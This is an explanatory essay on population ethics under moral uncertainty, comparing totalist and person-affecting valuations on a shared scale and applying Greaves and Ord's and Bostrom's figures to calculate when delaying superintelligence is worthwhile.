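# Comparing totalist and person-affecting values on a shared scale in decisions about the pace of AI

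## Two views of future people, and the problem of comparing them

Delaying advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may lower the risk that it causes human extinction, but people will die during the delay whom the technology might have saved. How these losses compare depends partly on whether it matters morally that future people get to live at all. This is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who comes into existence. Someone who thinks it matters will count the loss of every later generation as part of the harm of extinction, while someone who thinks it doesn't will see extinction mainly as the deaths of the people alive at the time, which are terrible in the same way as the deaths during the delay.

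The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a choice between two risky paths. If nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, about 170,000 people go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity stays exposed to its other dangers. If somebody does build it, everyone may die, but medicine may also advance far enough to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Waiting gives safety researchers time to make the second path less dangerous. Bostrom's comparison is with a heart patient who can postpone a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, and who may die of the disease in the meantime. (A badly run pause, he adds, could do more harm than good.)

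In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out the best timing from a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Extinction risk becomes a central concern from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which also counts generations that may never exist. He cites his own 2003 work, in which very long delays to technology could in theory be best if they lowered that risk. Replying to a critic of the paper's online version, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be one component of a more complex view.

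Someone who gives some weight to both totalism and person-affecting views needs a way to combine them. Totalism holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, so creating happy people adds no value. The following argument is meant to settle how to combine the two.

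1. Totalism and person-affecting views give the same value to a given change in a present person's welfare.
2. This agreement fixes a common scale, because the welfare of present people can serve as the unit for both.
3. On that scale, the totalist stake in preventing extinction is far larger than the person-affecting stake in avoiding the deaths that a delay causes.
4. The totalist stake therefore decides the matter, even for someone who thinks totalism is probably false.

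Nearly all of this argument appears in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. The book considers a person torn between total utilitarianism and a version that counts only people who already exist. It argues that the natural way to put the two theories on one scale is through the value of presently existing people, on which they agree. On that scale, the better option in almost any decision with some effect on humanity's long-term future is the one totalism favours, even if the person's credence in totalism (their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1) is very small. The book discusses the long-term future in general; the application to AI comes from combining its reasoning with a choice like Bostrom's. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) had earlier put numbers to the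 case of extinction risk.

The argument depends on step 1, the agreement premise that a year of life for a living person is worth the same on both views. If it were worth more on one view, the two views would not share the unit in step 2, and we could not put a size on the comparison in step 3.

### Totalism, presentism and necessitarianism

Philosophers write these views as value functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome. An outcome here covers the whole of history, and a person's welfare is a measure of how well their life as a whole goes for them. Write |X| for the number of people who ever live in outcome X and avg(X) for their average welfare. Totalism is then

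V(X) = |X| × avg(X),

which is just total welfare. The formula needs a zero point, and totalists usually put it at the level where a life becomes worth living. An extra person above that level makes the outcome better and an extra person below it makes the outcome worse.

Many people find the first half of that hard to accept. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that even a utilitarian need not accept it, because what counts is how an act would affect people, and an act cannot affect people who never exist. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, quotes the slogan from Narveson's 1973 paper on the subject, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Looking back on his papers on the subject, Narveson gives much the same sentence as their main point.

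The slogan is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose "neutral" means that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the world without them. As Greaves reports, John Broome showed that this leads to a contradiction. We could add a person at welfare 5, or the same person at welfare 100. If both resulting worlds are exactly as good as the original, they are exactly as good as each other, yet the second is plainly better. Presentism and necessitarianism avoid this problem by first fixing whose welfare counts and then adding it up.

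Presentism counts only people who exist at the time of the choice:

V(X) = |P| × avg(P), where P is everyone in X who presently exists.

Greaves and Ord also include past people in their wording, but this formula leaves them out. The difference doesn't affect a decision as long as nothing done now can change how well past lives went, because past people then add the same amount to the value of every option.

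Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option one chooses:

V(X) = |N| × avg(N), where N is everyone who exists in all the alternatives.

Suppose Ada is alive now, Ben is not yet alive but will exist under either option, and Cora will exist only under option 2.

| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Totalism | Presentism | Necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 60 | 40 | – | 100 | 60 | 100 |
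| Option 2 | 50 | 55 | 30 | 135 | 50 | 105 |

On totalism, option 2 is better by 35, because Ben gains 15 and Cora gains 30, while Ada loses 10. On presentism, only Ada's loss counts, so option 1 is better by 10. On necessitarianism, Ada's loss and Ben's gain both count, so option 2 is better by 5.

The necessitarian result depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add a third option on which Ada lives alone. Ben no longer exists on every option, so he drops out of the sum, and option 1 is now better than option 2 by 10, although neither option has changed. Greaves gives a case of this kind as an objection to necessitarianism. In decisions about the pace of AI, the two person-affecting theories probably give similar results anyway. Delaying such a disruptive technology would change when and with whom a great many people have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone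 would exist on both options. Necessitarianism would then count few people whom presentism leaves out.

Each of these theories has implications that are hard to accept. Presentism implies that it makes no difference whether people not yet alive have blissful lives or hellish ones, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of it in this form. Totalism implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world, however good, there is a better one containing a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Several philosophers have proved that certain sets of very plausible conditions on a theory of population are inconsistent, so every theory must violate at least one condition in each set. Greaves and Ord think we should therefore be uncertain about which theory is correct.

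### Expected moral value and its unit

Someone unsure which moral theory is right could follow the one they find most likely. Greaves and Ord object that this can go badly wrong when credence is spread thinly. Someone whose favourite theory has a credence of 10% might pick an option that they are 90% sure is much worse than another. The verdict also depends on how theories are divided. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, who then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The rival is now the favourite, though the person's doubts about the choice have not changed.

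Expected moral value avoids both troubles. One takes the value that each theory gives to an option, multiplies it by one's credence in the theory, and adds up the results:

EMV(A) = c₁V₁(A) + c₂V₂(A) + …

Here c₁ is the credence in the first theory, V₁(A) is the value of option A on that theory, and so on. The best option is the one with the highest sum. People already treat uncertainty about facts this way. A bicycle left unlocked outside an office may have less than a 5% chance of being stolen on a given day, but its owner still locks it, because turning a key takes so little effort compared with how bad it would be to lose the bicycle. Similarly, a person may have 60% of their credence in moral theories on which A is slightly better than B and still do best to choose B, if A is vastly worse on the remaining theories.

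MacAskill and colleagues defend the same rule, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Part of their argument is that people often cannot tell whether their uncertainty is empirical or moral. Someone may be unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes anything a person. They argue that it would be odd if she had to settle this before deciding what to eat.

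If we take the numbers in the table at face value and divide credence equally between totalism and presentism, the rule favours option 2 in the case of Ada, Ben and Cora by ½ × 35 − ½ × 10 = 12.5. The totalist preference is 3.5 times the size of the presentist one. If this stake ratio is R, the totalist option wins whenever the credence in totalism is more than 1/(1 + R) of the combined credence in the two theories. The threshold is about 22% here, and would be about 0.1% if R were 1,000. Philosophers call it swamping when one theory settles the result despite a low credence because so much more is at stake on it.

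But nothing so far justifies taking the numbers at face value. If we multiply every presentist value by seven, option 1 scores 420 and option 2 scores 350. The ranking and the ratios between differences in value stay the same, so a presentist could use the new numbers for every purpose the old ones served. Yet the difference between the options is now 70 for presentism and still 35 for totalism, so totalism needs a credence of more than two thirds to prevail. Greaves and Ord warn, when they list their value functions, that the formulas do not imply that a unit on one theory equals a unit on another.

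Their own illustration involves the average view, on which an outcome is as good as the average welfare of the people in it. Population A consists of 4 people at welfare 50, population B of 16 people at welfare 25. The average view ranks A higher, by 50 to 25. Totalism ranks B higher, by 400 to 200. With a credence of one half in each theory, the obvious calculation is

EMV(B) − EMV(A) = ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5,

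and B wins. Now express the average view in smaller units, so that A has a value of 50 million and B a value of 25 million, and leave totalism as it was. The average view is still the same theory, with A twice as good as B, but the first term of the sum has become minus 12.5 million and A wins overwhelmingly. Any multiplier above 8 is enough to reverse the verdict. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values would do no harm, since it cancels when one option's value is subtracted from the other's. The multiplier does not cancel, and if all that a theory supplies is a ranking and the ratios between differences in value, nothing in either theory says which multiplier is right.

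An intertheoretic comparison supplies the missing information by stating how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another. Some philosophers deny that any such statement can be true. Others have proposed three kinds of method for making these comparisons. Structural methods use only the mathematical shape of each theory's value function, for instance by giving every theory the same range from worst option to best, or the same variance across options. Universal-scale methods assume that amounts of value mean the same thing whichever moral theory is true, much as a kilogram does in rival theories of physics, and that each theory already has its place on the scale. Common-ground scaling starts from the content that two theories share and sets its value equal on both, as step 2 of the argument does with the welfare of present people.

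## Greaves and Ord's extinction case: present people's welfare as the shared unit

Common-ground scaling needs a reason to give the shared part of two theories the same value on both. MacAskill and colleagues offer one, using two utilitarian theories, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. The theories agree completely about any choice that affects only humans. It therefore seems natural to say that a human life is worth the same on both, and that the second theory adds the value of animals. MacAskill and colleagues call this a varied-extension case because the theories differ only in how far they extend the class of things that matter.

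To see what denying this would mean, suppose that an animal's life is worth half a human's on the all-sentient theory, and that only three outcomes are possible.

| | Humans-only theory | All-sentient theory, equal human lives | All-sentient theory, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

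In the middle column, a human life has the same value on the all-sentient theory as on the humans-only theory. The last column uses a version of the philosopher Ted Lockhart's rule that every theory has the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. Lockhart compared this to an election, where each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. Under his rule, a human life is worth a fifth as much on the all-sentient theory as on the humans-only theory, solely because animals have value too.

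The choice of column can change what a person should do. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two theories can save either 10 humans or 60 animals. On the humans-only theory, saving the humans is better by 10. On the all-sentient theory, the 60 animals are worth 30 humans, so if human lives are equal across the theories, saving the animals is better by 20 and has the higher expected moral value. If the theories' ranges are equal instead, the 20 shrinks to 4, and saving the humans has the higher expected moral value.

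MacAskill and colleagues think that equal ranges misrepresent the second theory. Someone in the world with 800 animals who comes to believe that animals matter should conclude that the world contains much more value than she had thought. Equal ranges imply instead that the total has stayed the same and the humans have lost most of their value. They also reject Lockhart's appeal to fairness, because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly.

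The argument is aimed at structural methods, so it only has to show that someone who values humans equally on both theories is not making a mistake. The agreement premise is stronger because it requires equal value to be the right comparison, or at least the one that deserves most credence. A defender of equal ranges could also reject the intuition about animals. MacAskill and colleagues answer that such intuitions are part of the reason for thinking that moral theories can be compared at all, so rejecting them makes it harder to resist someone who denies that any comparison is possible.

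### From animals to future people

MacAskill and colleagues find the comparison just as obvious when the theories differ over future people, and Greaves and Ord give a general reason. Totalism and presentism seem to agree that people's welfare is valuable and to disagree only about whose welfare is. If so, an extra year of life for someone alive today is worth the same on both theories, while an extra year for each of ten future people is worth ten times that on totalism and nothing on presentism.

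Describing the person's uncertainty in a certain way can also make a common unit seem natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone torn between a theory on which only welfare matters and one on which beauty matters too. She is certain that welfare has value and unsure whether beauty does, so it seems natural for her to give a unit of welfare the same value under both theories. Similarly, someone torn between presentism and totalism may be certain that the welfare of living people matters and unsure whether the welfare of future people does too.

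The encyclopedia entry makes the point only for some versions of what the person believes, and the same limit applies here. The description fits someone whose only doubt is about whose welfare counts. If she would also change her mind about why welfare matters, or how much, her two theories differ in more than whose welfare they count.

Agreement about how present people's interests trade off against one another does not by itself establish the common unit. If every value in presentism is multiplied by seven, as in the case of Ada, Ben and Cora, the theory still agrees with totalism on every ratio that concerns only present people, but it gives each of their years seven times the value. If anything rules this version out, it is the claim that the two views differ only over whose welfare counts. Greaves and Ord put this cautiously, writing that there "appears to be a natural way" to compare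 the theories. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend a universal scale, would treat the multiplied version as a separate theory and ask how much credence it deserves alongside the ordinary one.

### Where the ratio of 99 comes from

Greaves and Ord apply the common unit to a choice between two options, Safe and Risky. Risky makes everyone now alive slightly better off, but it adds a small chance that no generation will follow the present one. They use four figures, which they offer as illustrations that they consider quite reasonable:

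- Humanity can expect to last another million years.
- Seven billion new people are born in each century, and each lives for 100 years.
- Choosing Safe costs every present person 0.1% of their lifetime welfare, which is about five weeks of a 100-year life.
- Choosing Safe lowers the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

A million years is 10,000 centuries, so at 7 billion people per century, the future contains 70 trillion people. A 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of losing them is worth 700 million lives in expectation. The sacrifice is 0.1% of 7 billion lifetimes, or 7 million lifetimes. If future lives are about as good as present ones, we can measure both amounts in the same unit, one lifetime of welfare.

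| Effect of choosing Safe, in lifetimes | Totalism | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of present people | −7 million | −7 million |
| Future lives, in expectation | +700 million | 0 |
| Total | +693 million | −7 million |

Totalism favours Safe by 693 million lifetimes, after subtracting the 7 million that present people give up. The person-affecting view favours Risky by 7 million. The stake ratio is 693 ÷ 7 = 99.

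Safe therefore has the higher expected moral value whenever credence in totalism is more than 1/99 (about 1%) of credence in the person-affecting view. Someone with 2% credence in totalism and 98% in the person-affecting view should choose Safe, because its expected moral value is higher by 0.02 × 693 million − 0.98 × 7 million = 7 million lifetimes.

On the agreement premise, both views give present people's welfare the same value, so choosing Safe loses 7 million lifetimes whichever view is true. It gains 700 million only if totalism is true, so a 1% credence in totalism is enough to break even. The threshold is higher on the version of presentism that multiplies every value by seven. The person-affecting stake would then be 49 million, the stake ratio about 14, and the break-even credence about 6.6%.

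Greaves and Ord think that nobody's credence in totalism and similar theories should fall much below 1%, however implausible they find the Repugnant Conclusion, because the subject is so unsettled. That is almost exactly the threshold in their example, so a person with 1% credence would be close to indifferent between Safe and Risky. Figures modestly less favourable to Safe would make her prefer Risky.

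### How much depends on the figures

A formula shows what such changes would do. Let P be the number of present people and N the expected number of future people if humanity survives. Let s be the fraction of their lifetime welfare that present people give up, and d the resulting fall in the probability of extinction. The stake ratio is then

R = (N/P) × (d/s) − 1.

In the example, N/P is 10,000 and d/s is 1/100, which gives 10,000 × 1/100 − 1 = 99. The choice about delaying AI has a similar form, where the main sacrifice is the deaths that occur during the delay.

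Before the final subtraction, R is proportional to humanity's expected lifespan. If we expect humanity to last 100,000 years instead of a million, R falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10%. At 10,000 years, R is zero and even a convinced totalist has no reason to prefer Safe.

Greaves and Ord regard a million years as, if anything, a very conservative estimate of humanity's expected lifespan. *Homo sapiens* has already existed for 200,000 years, mammalian species last one to two million years on average, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for more than a billion years. An expected lifespan is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of a very long future can raise it a great deal. For example, a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years adds 10 million years.

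These comparisons come mostly from natural history, but humanity may be much more dangerous to itself than other mammals are to themselves. With a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity's expected lifespan would be about 10,000 years, the point at which R reaches zero. An expected lifespan of a million years requires giving some weight to futures in which the risk later falls. That seems reasonable, but the totalist stake then depends on a forecast of how safe later centuries will be as well as on the size of the present risk.

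The example also leaves out the harm extinction would do to present people, which matters to the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord model extinction as the absence of later generations, so present people live out their lives whatever happens. If extinction would instead deprive each of them of half a lifetime, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk would save present people 35,000 lifetimes in expectation, far fewer than the 7 million sacrificed. But if Safe lowered the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points for the same sacrifice, it would save present people more than it took from them. Both views would then favour Safe, leaving no conflict for a common scale to resolve.

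Greaves and Ord get a stake ratio of about 100 million for a second case, settling other planets. They imagine 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Present people would lose 10% of their quality of life for a century. These figures are more speculative than those for extinction, but the result holds under large changes to them. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio is still about 49.

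MacAskill and colleagues argue more broadly that total utilitarianism prevails in almost any decision affecting the long-term future, because the expected number of future people far exceeds the number alive now. They put the present population at seven billion and the expected future population at least in the tens of trillions. Even a one in ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species gives 10 to 20 trillion, and any real chance of spreading beyond Earth would give far more. They accept that total utilitarianism swamps its person-affecting rival on this scale, but deny that this discredits the scale.

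Swamping depends on how much a decision changes the long-term future relative to what it sacrifices, as well as on the number of future people. If the Safe and Risky example has 10 trillion future people and the other figures stay the same, the stake ratio falls to about 13, and totalism needs roughly 7% of the combined credence to prevail. If Safe then lowered the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it would save a million future lives in expectation but lose 7 million lifetimes, so total utilitarianism itself would favour Risky. Many decisions may have a large enough effect for swamping to occur, but showing this requires an estimate of that effect.

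### When the future population grows without limit

Greaves and Ord also prove a result that does not depend on these estimates. If the number of possible future people grows while everything else in the choice between Safe and Risky stays the same, including how good the future lives are, the amount by which totalism favours Safe grows without bound. Every rival theory in their main comparison that favours Risky does so by an amount that stays below some finite limit. So for any nonzero credence in totalism, Safe has the higher expected moral value once the number of possible future people is large enough.

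The rivals include presentism, necessitarianism, the average view, and theories on which each extra person adds less value than the one before. All of them rank every pair of outcomes and assign a size to the difference in value between them. Greaves and Ord set aside theories on which some outcomes cannot be compared, or on which A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so the result does not cover those.

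The limit result holds on any scale that does not change with the size of the population. If every presentist value is multiplied by a million, the presentist stake in Risky rises from 7 million to 7 trillion, but it stays there as the future population grows, and the totalist stake eventually exceeds it. The result therefore does not need the agreement premise. Even if a year of a living person's life were worth far more on presentism than on totalism, totalism would determine the decision if the future population were large enough.

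But "large enough" may be larger than any population we can expect. With the millionfold multiplier and equal credence in the two theories, the totalist stake matches the person-affecting one only if the future contains about 700 quadrillion people. At 7 billion people a century, that would take 10 billion years, several times longer than the Earth is likely to remain habitable. The limit result is still true, but the person-affecting stake would be larger on any realistic forecast for a humanity that stayed on Earth. In practice, we still need a common unit, or at least a rough idea of how far the two units differ.

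A theory avoids the limit result only if it favours Risky by an amount that grows without bound as the threatened population grows. Presentism and necessitarianism do not meet this condition in the example, because on both views the stake is 7 million lifetimes however many people would have followed. Greaves and Ord mention an artificial theory that does meet it, the Reverse Total View, which assigns each outcome the negative of its totalist value. They consider this theory completely implausible and doubt that any serious theory meets the condition, though a person-affecting view that counted future misery but not future happiness might.

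They do acknowledge one partial exception among established theories. A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed amount α from each person's welfare before adding up:

V(X) = (avg(X) − α) × |X|.

In a critical-level theory, an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above a critical level α. Totalism is the critical-level theory with α equal to zero. When someone has credence in several of these theories, ranking outcomes by expected moral value is equivalent to using a single theory whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. For example, 40% credence in totalism and 10% in a theory with critical level α have the same effect as 50% credence in a theory with critical level α/5.

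Strictly speaking, this averaged theory prevails in the limit of large populations. If future lives are better than the averaged critical level, it favours Safe, as totalism does. If they are worse, a large future is bad, and the theory favours Risky more strongly with each additional person. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people will be well enough off for the theory to favour Safe. Someone with a lot of credence in a high critical level, or with a bleak forecast of future lives, could use the same reasoning to favour Risky.

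Greaves and Ord leave open whether totalism would prevail on structural scales at realistic population sizes, writing that "all bets are off". The narrowest structural method sets the difference in value between the two options being compared to be equal under both theories. The stake ratio is therefore always 1, however many future people are at stake, and the choice follows the theory with the higher credence.

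## A one-year delay of superintelligence, counted on the shared scale

In the choice between Safe and Risky, every living person gives up about five weeks of life. The losses from delaying superintelligence would be much less even. Most people would live through the delay and lose little, but those who died during it might each lose centuries of life if the technology could have kept them alive. The figures in Bostrom's two papers on this trade-off, together with Greaves and Ord's, are enough to calculate a stake ratio for a one-year delay.

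### Bostrom's case for caution in 2003

Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that our galactic supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each, so a civilisation that settled all of it could sustain 10²³ people. On these figures, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. At first, this seems to give a utilitarian who counts those lives an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

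However, a delay loses only the lives that would have come first, while extinction loses all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. (Existential risk is the risk of anything that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.) In Greaves and Ord's extinction case, humanity has only a million years ahead of it, so the same reasoning gives 10,000 years, still far longer than any realistic delay.

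For a person-affecting utilitarian, the answer depends on whether anyone alive today will live to benefit from settling space. Bostrom means someone whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, which is close to necessitarianism. If nobody alive today will benefit, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom puts this disaster in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease. Lowering the risk of extinction would then be very important but would not override everything else.

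But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that let some living people survive for an extremely long time. Those people would gain an enormous amount, but only if humanity survived and the technology arrived before they died. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety, while the total utilitarian, in his words, "should always opt to maximize safety".

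### The timing model of 2026

*Astronomical Waste* leaves that balance without a calculation, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supplies one for people alive now. Bostrom assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is roughly 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching when

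(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be one third. This does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, as the paper's author has since stressed to a reader. The inequality shows only when life expectancy rises.

A second model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant proportion each year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. Each further year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it also exposes everyone to another year of ordinary mortality. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

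(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Launching at that point gives present people the most expected years of life. If the risk starts below this level, launching immediately is best for them. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives the following results.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
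| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, most of the risk is gone within a year or two. Across the combinations Bostrom tabulates, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

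These delays are probably too short. At a yearly risk of 1/40, 200 million out of 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as actually do. The average lifespan is right, but a constant risk puts too many deaths early, when most people alive today will die several decades from now. If we instead use the current death rate of about 0.78% a year, the best delay in the 10% row grows from 9.4 years to about 20. That is too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. The best delay is probably between the two.

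In Bostrom's model, discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best delay, because the centuries that success would bring then count for less. The best delay is shorter if life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer. Bostrom also tries giving less weight to extra years in an already long life, and giving priority to the worst off. A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence could matter much more, though he does not estimate how likely one is. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a wait of 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than a wait of ten years does now.

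The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a sufficiently capable system exists but nobody has deployed it widely, since researchers could then study the system itself. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

Earlier models of timing mostly took the impersonal perspective. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder, which compares the danger of launching with the other extinction risks that build up while humanity waits. Binder's model leaves ordinary deaths during a delay out of the trade-off, although they make up nearly all the harm from delay in Bostrom's own model.

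### Replies to the person-affecting framing

Bostrom told readers that one might work out the implications of a view one does not fully accept because ethics may be complicated enough to need a divide-and-conquer strategy, which takes one element at a time. The person-affecting stance might be a "caucus" in a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. This approach is reasonable, but someone still has to combine the elements, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

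The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to this. He calls the passage in which Bostrom adopts the person-affecting perspective a "deniability clause", because if anyone complains that the paper recommends recklessness, Bostrom can answer that he only calculated what one perspective implies. Readers still come away with a case for haste. Häggström thinks a scholar is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first, especially if the second half may come too late.

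His worry about readers has some support. Clark (2026) wrote about the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", which leaves out the condition that only existing people count. Bostrom states that condition in his abstract and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The objection is about how people will use the calculation, and it gives no reason to think the calculation is wrong for someone who believes that only existing people count.

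Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Neither side of the comparison accounts for this, because totalism and the person-affecting views here rank outcomes by welfare alone. Someone who accepts the requirement could think a launch was wrong even if both theories favoured it. Nobody would ask the people who die during a delay for their consent either, though many would say that failing to save people is different from gambling with their lives.

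Another reader discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On the life-expectancy calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors can expect 1,400 years of life in either case. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations has a reason to prefer them to the gamble, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected numbers match. That may explain why the lottery seems so much worse, but it doesn't address the possible descendants, who would make an enormous difference to a totalist and are left out of the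 person-affecting calculation.

### A year's delay in life-years

The following example combines Bostrom's figures with Greaves and Ord's. None of them makes this calculation, and the fall in risk is an assumption, chosen to be small enough for the two views to disagree.

- The delay lasts one year, during which 62 million people die, at 170,000 a day. Each of them would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years.
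- It lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.
- Extinction would take 1,400 years from each of the 8 billion people now alive.
- It would also prevent 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years of later people's lives. This is the 70 trillion people of Greaves and Ord's extinction case, at 100 years each.

The deaths remove 62 million × 1,400 = 86.8 billion life-years. The lower risk saves, in expectation, 0.001 × 8 billion × 1,400 = 11.2 billion life-years for present people and 7,000 billion for later generations.

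| Effect of the delay, in billions of life-years | Totalism | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the year | −86.8 | −86.8 |
| Present people saved from extinction, in expectation | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Later people's lives, in expectation | +7,000 | 0 |
| Total | +6,924.4 | −75.6 |

The delay is worse by about 7.6 × 10¹⁰ life-years on the person-affecting view and better by about 6.9 × 10¹² on totalism, so the stake ratio is about 92. The delay therefore has higher expected moral value whenever totalism has more than about 1.1% of the two views' combined credence. The ratio is close to the 99 in the Safe and Risky example because the sacrifice and the fall in risk are both about a hundred times larger here.

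The first two rows rely on the agreement premise. If a living person's years were worth ten times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism, the stake ratio would be about 9, and totalism would need about 10% of the combined credence.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the medicine would have saved everyone who dies during the year, although about 6 million people would die in a year even at the mortality of healthy 20-year-olds. Excluding those 6 million deaths raises the ratio to about 103. The example also treats the launch as almost certain to succeed. If there were a 50% chance of catastrophe, someone who died while waiting would have lost only a 50% chance of 1,400 years. The loss from the deaths would then be about half as large, and the ratio would be about 216. With Bostrom's constant 1/40 risk of death, 200 million people would die during the year, and the ratio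 would fall to about 25.

The length of life at stake matters more than any of these. If success gave present people 14,000 years each instead of 1,400, the ratio would fall to about 8, provided the later future stayed the same size. But the later future might also be larger, since a world that could extend present people's lives this much could presumably do the same for their descendants.

The future could also be far larger. The figure of 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years is for a humanity that stays on Earth at roughly its present numbers. If humanity settled the supercluster, as in *Astronomical Waste*, a single century would contain 10²⁵ life-years. With a future of that size, the stake ratio would be about 130 billion, and almost any credence in totalism would be enough.

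The assumed fall in risk has to be a net figure. Humanity remains exposed to pandemics, war and other dangers during the delay, and a successful superintelligence might have reduced them. If the extra year added 0.1 points to the risk of extinction from these dangers, it would cancel the whole benefit. Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could make AI itself more dangerous. Development might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. In such cases both views would oppose the delay.

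### When the two views agree

A one-year delay leads to the deaths of 62 million of the 8 billion people alive, or about 0.78%. Each of them loses 1,400 years of life, the same as everyone would lose in an extinction. So if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.78 percentage points, it saves more present people in expectation than it loses, and the person-affecting view favours it too. Totalism opposes the delay if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.0012 percentage points, or 1 in 81,000. The two views conflict only when the reduction in risk is between these limits.

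| Fall in extinction risk, in percentage points | Person-affecting view (billions of life-years) | Totalism (billions of life-years) | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −87 | −17 | both oppose |
| 0.01 | −86 | +614 | 7 |
| 0.1 | −76 | +6,924 | 92 |
| 0.5 | −31 | +34,969 | 1,135 |
| 1 | +25 | +70,025 | both favour |

We need a common scale only between the two limits. Within that range, the stake ratio rises steeply near the upper limit, partly because delaying and not delaying are almost equally good there on the person-affecting view.

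These limits help explain some of the disagreement about how fast AI should advance. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) writes that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both judgements fit the person-affecting calculation. Ten points is about 13 times the limit for a single year, while a decade of deaths at the current rate is about 7.8% of the population, far more than the one point gained. A totalist would accept both delays. The stake ratio for the ten-year delay is again about 92, since every figure is ten times as large as in the example.

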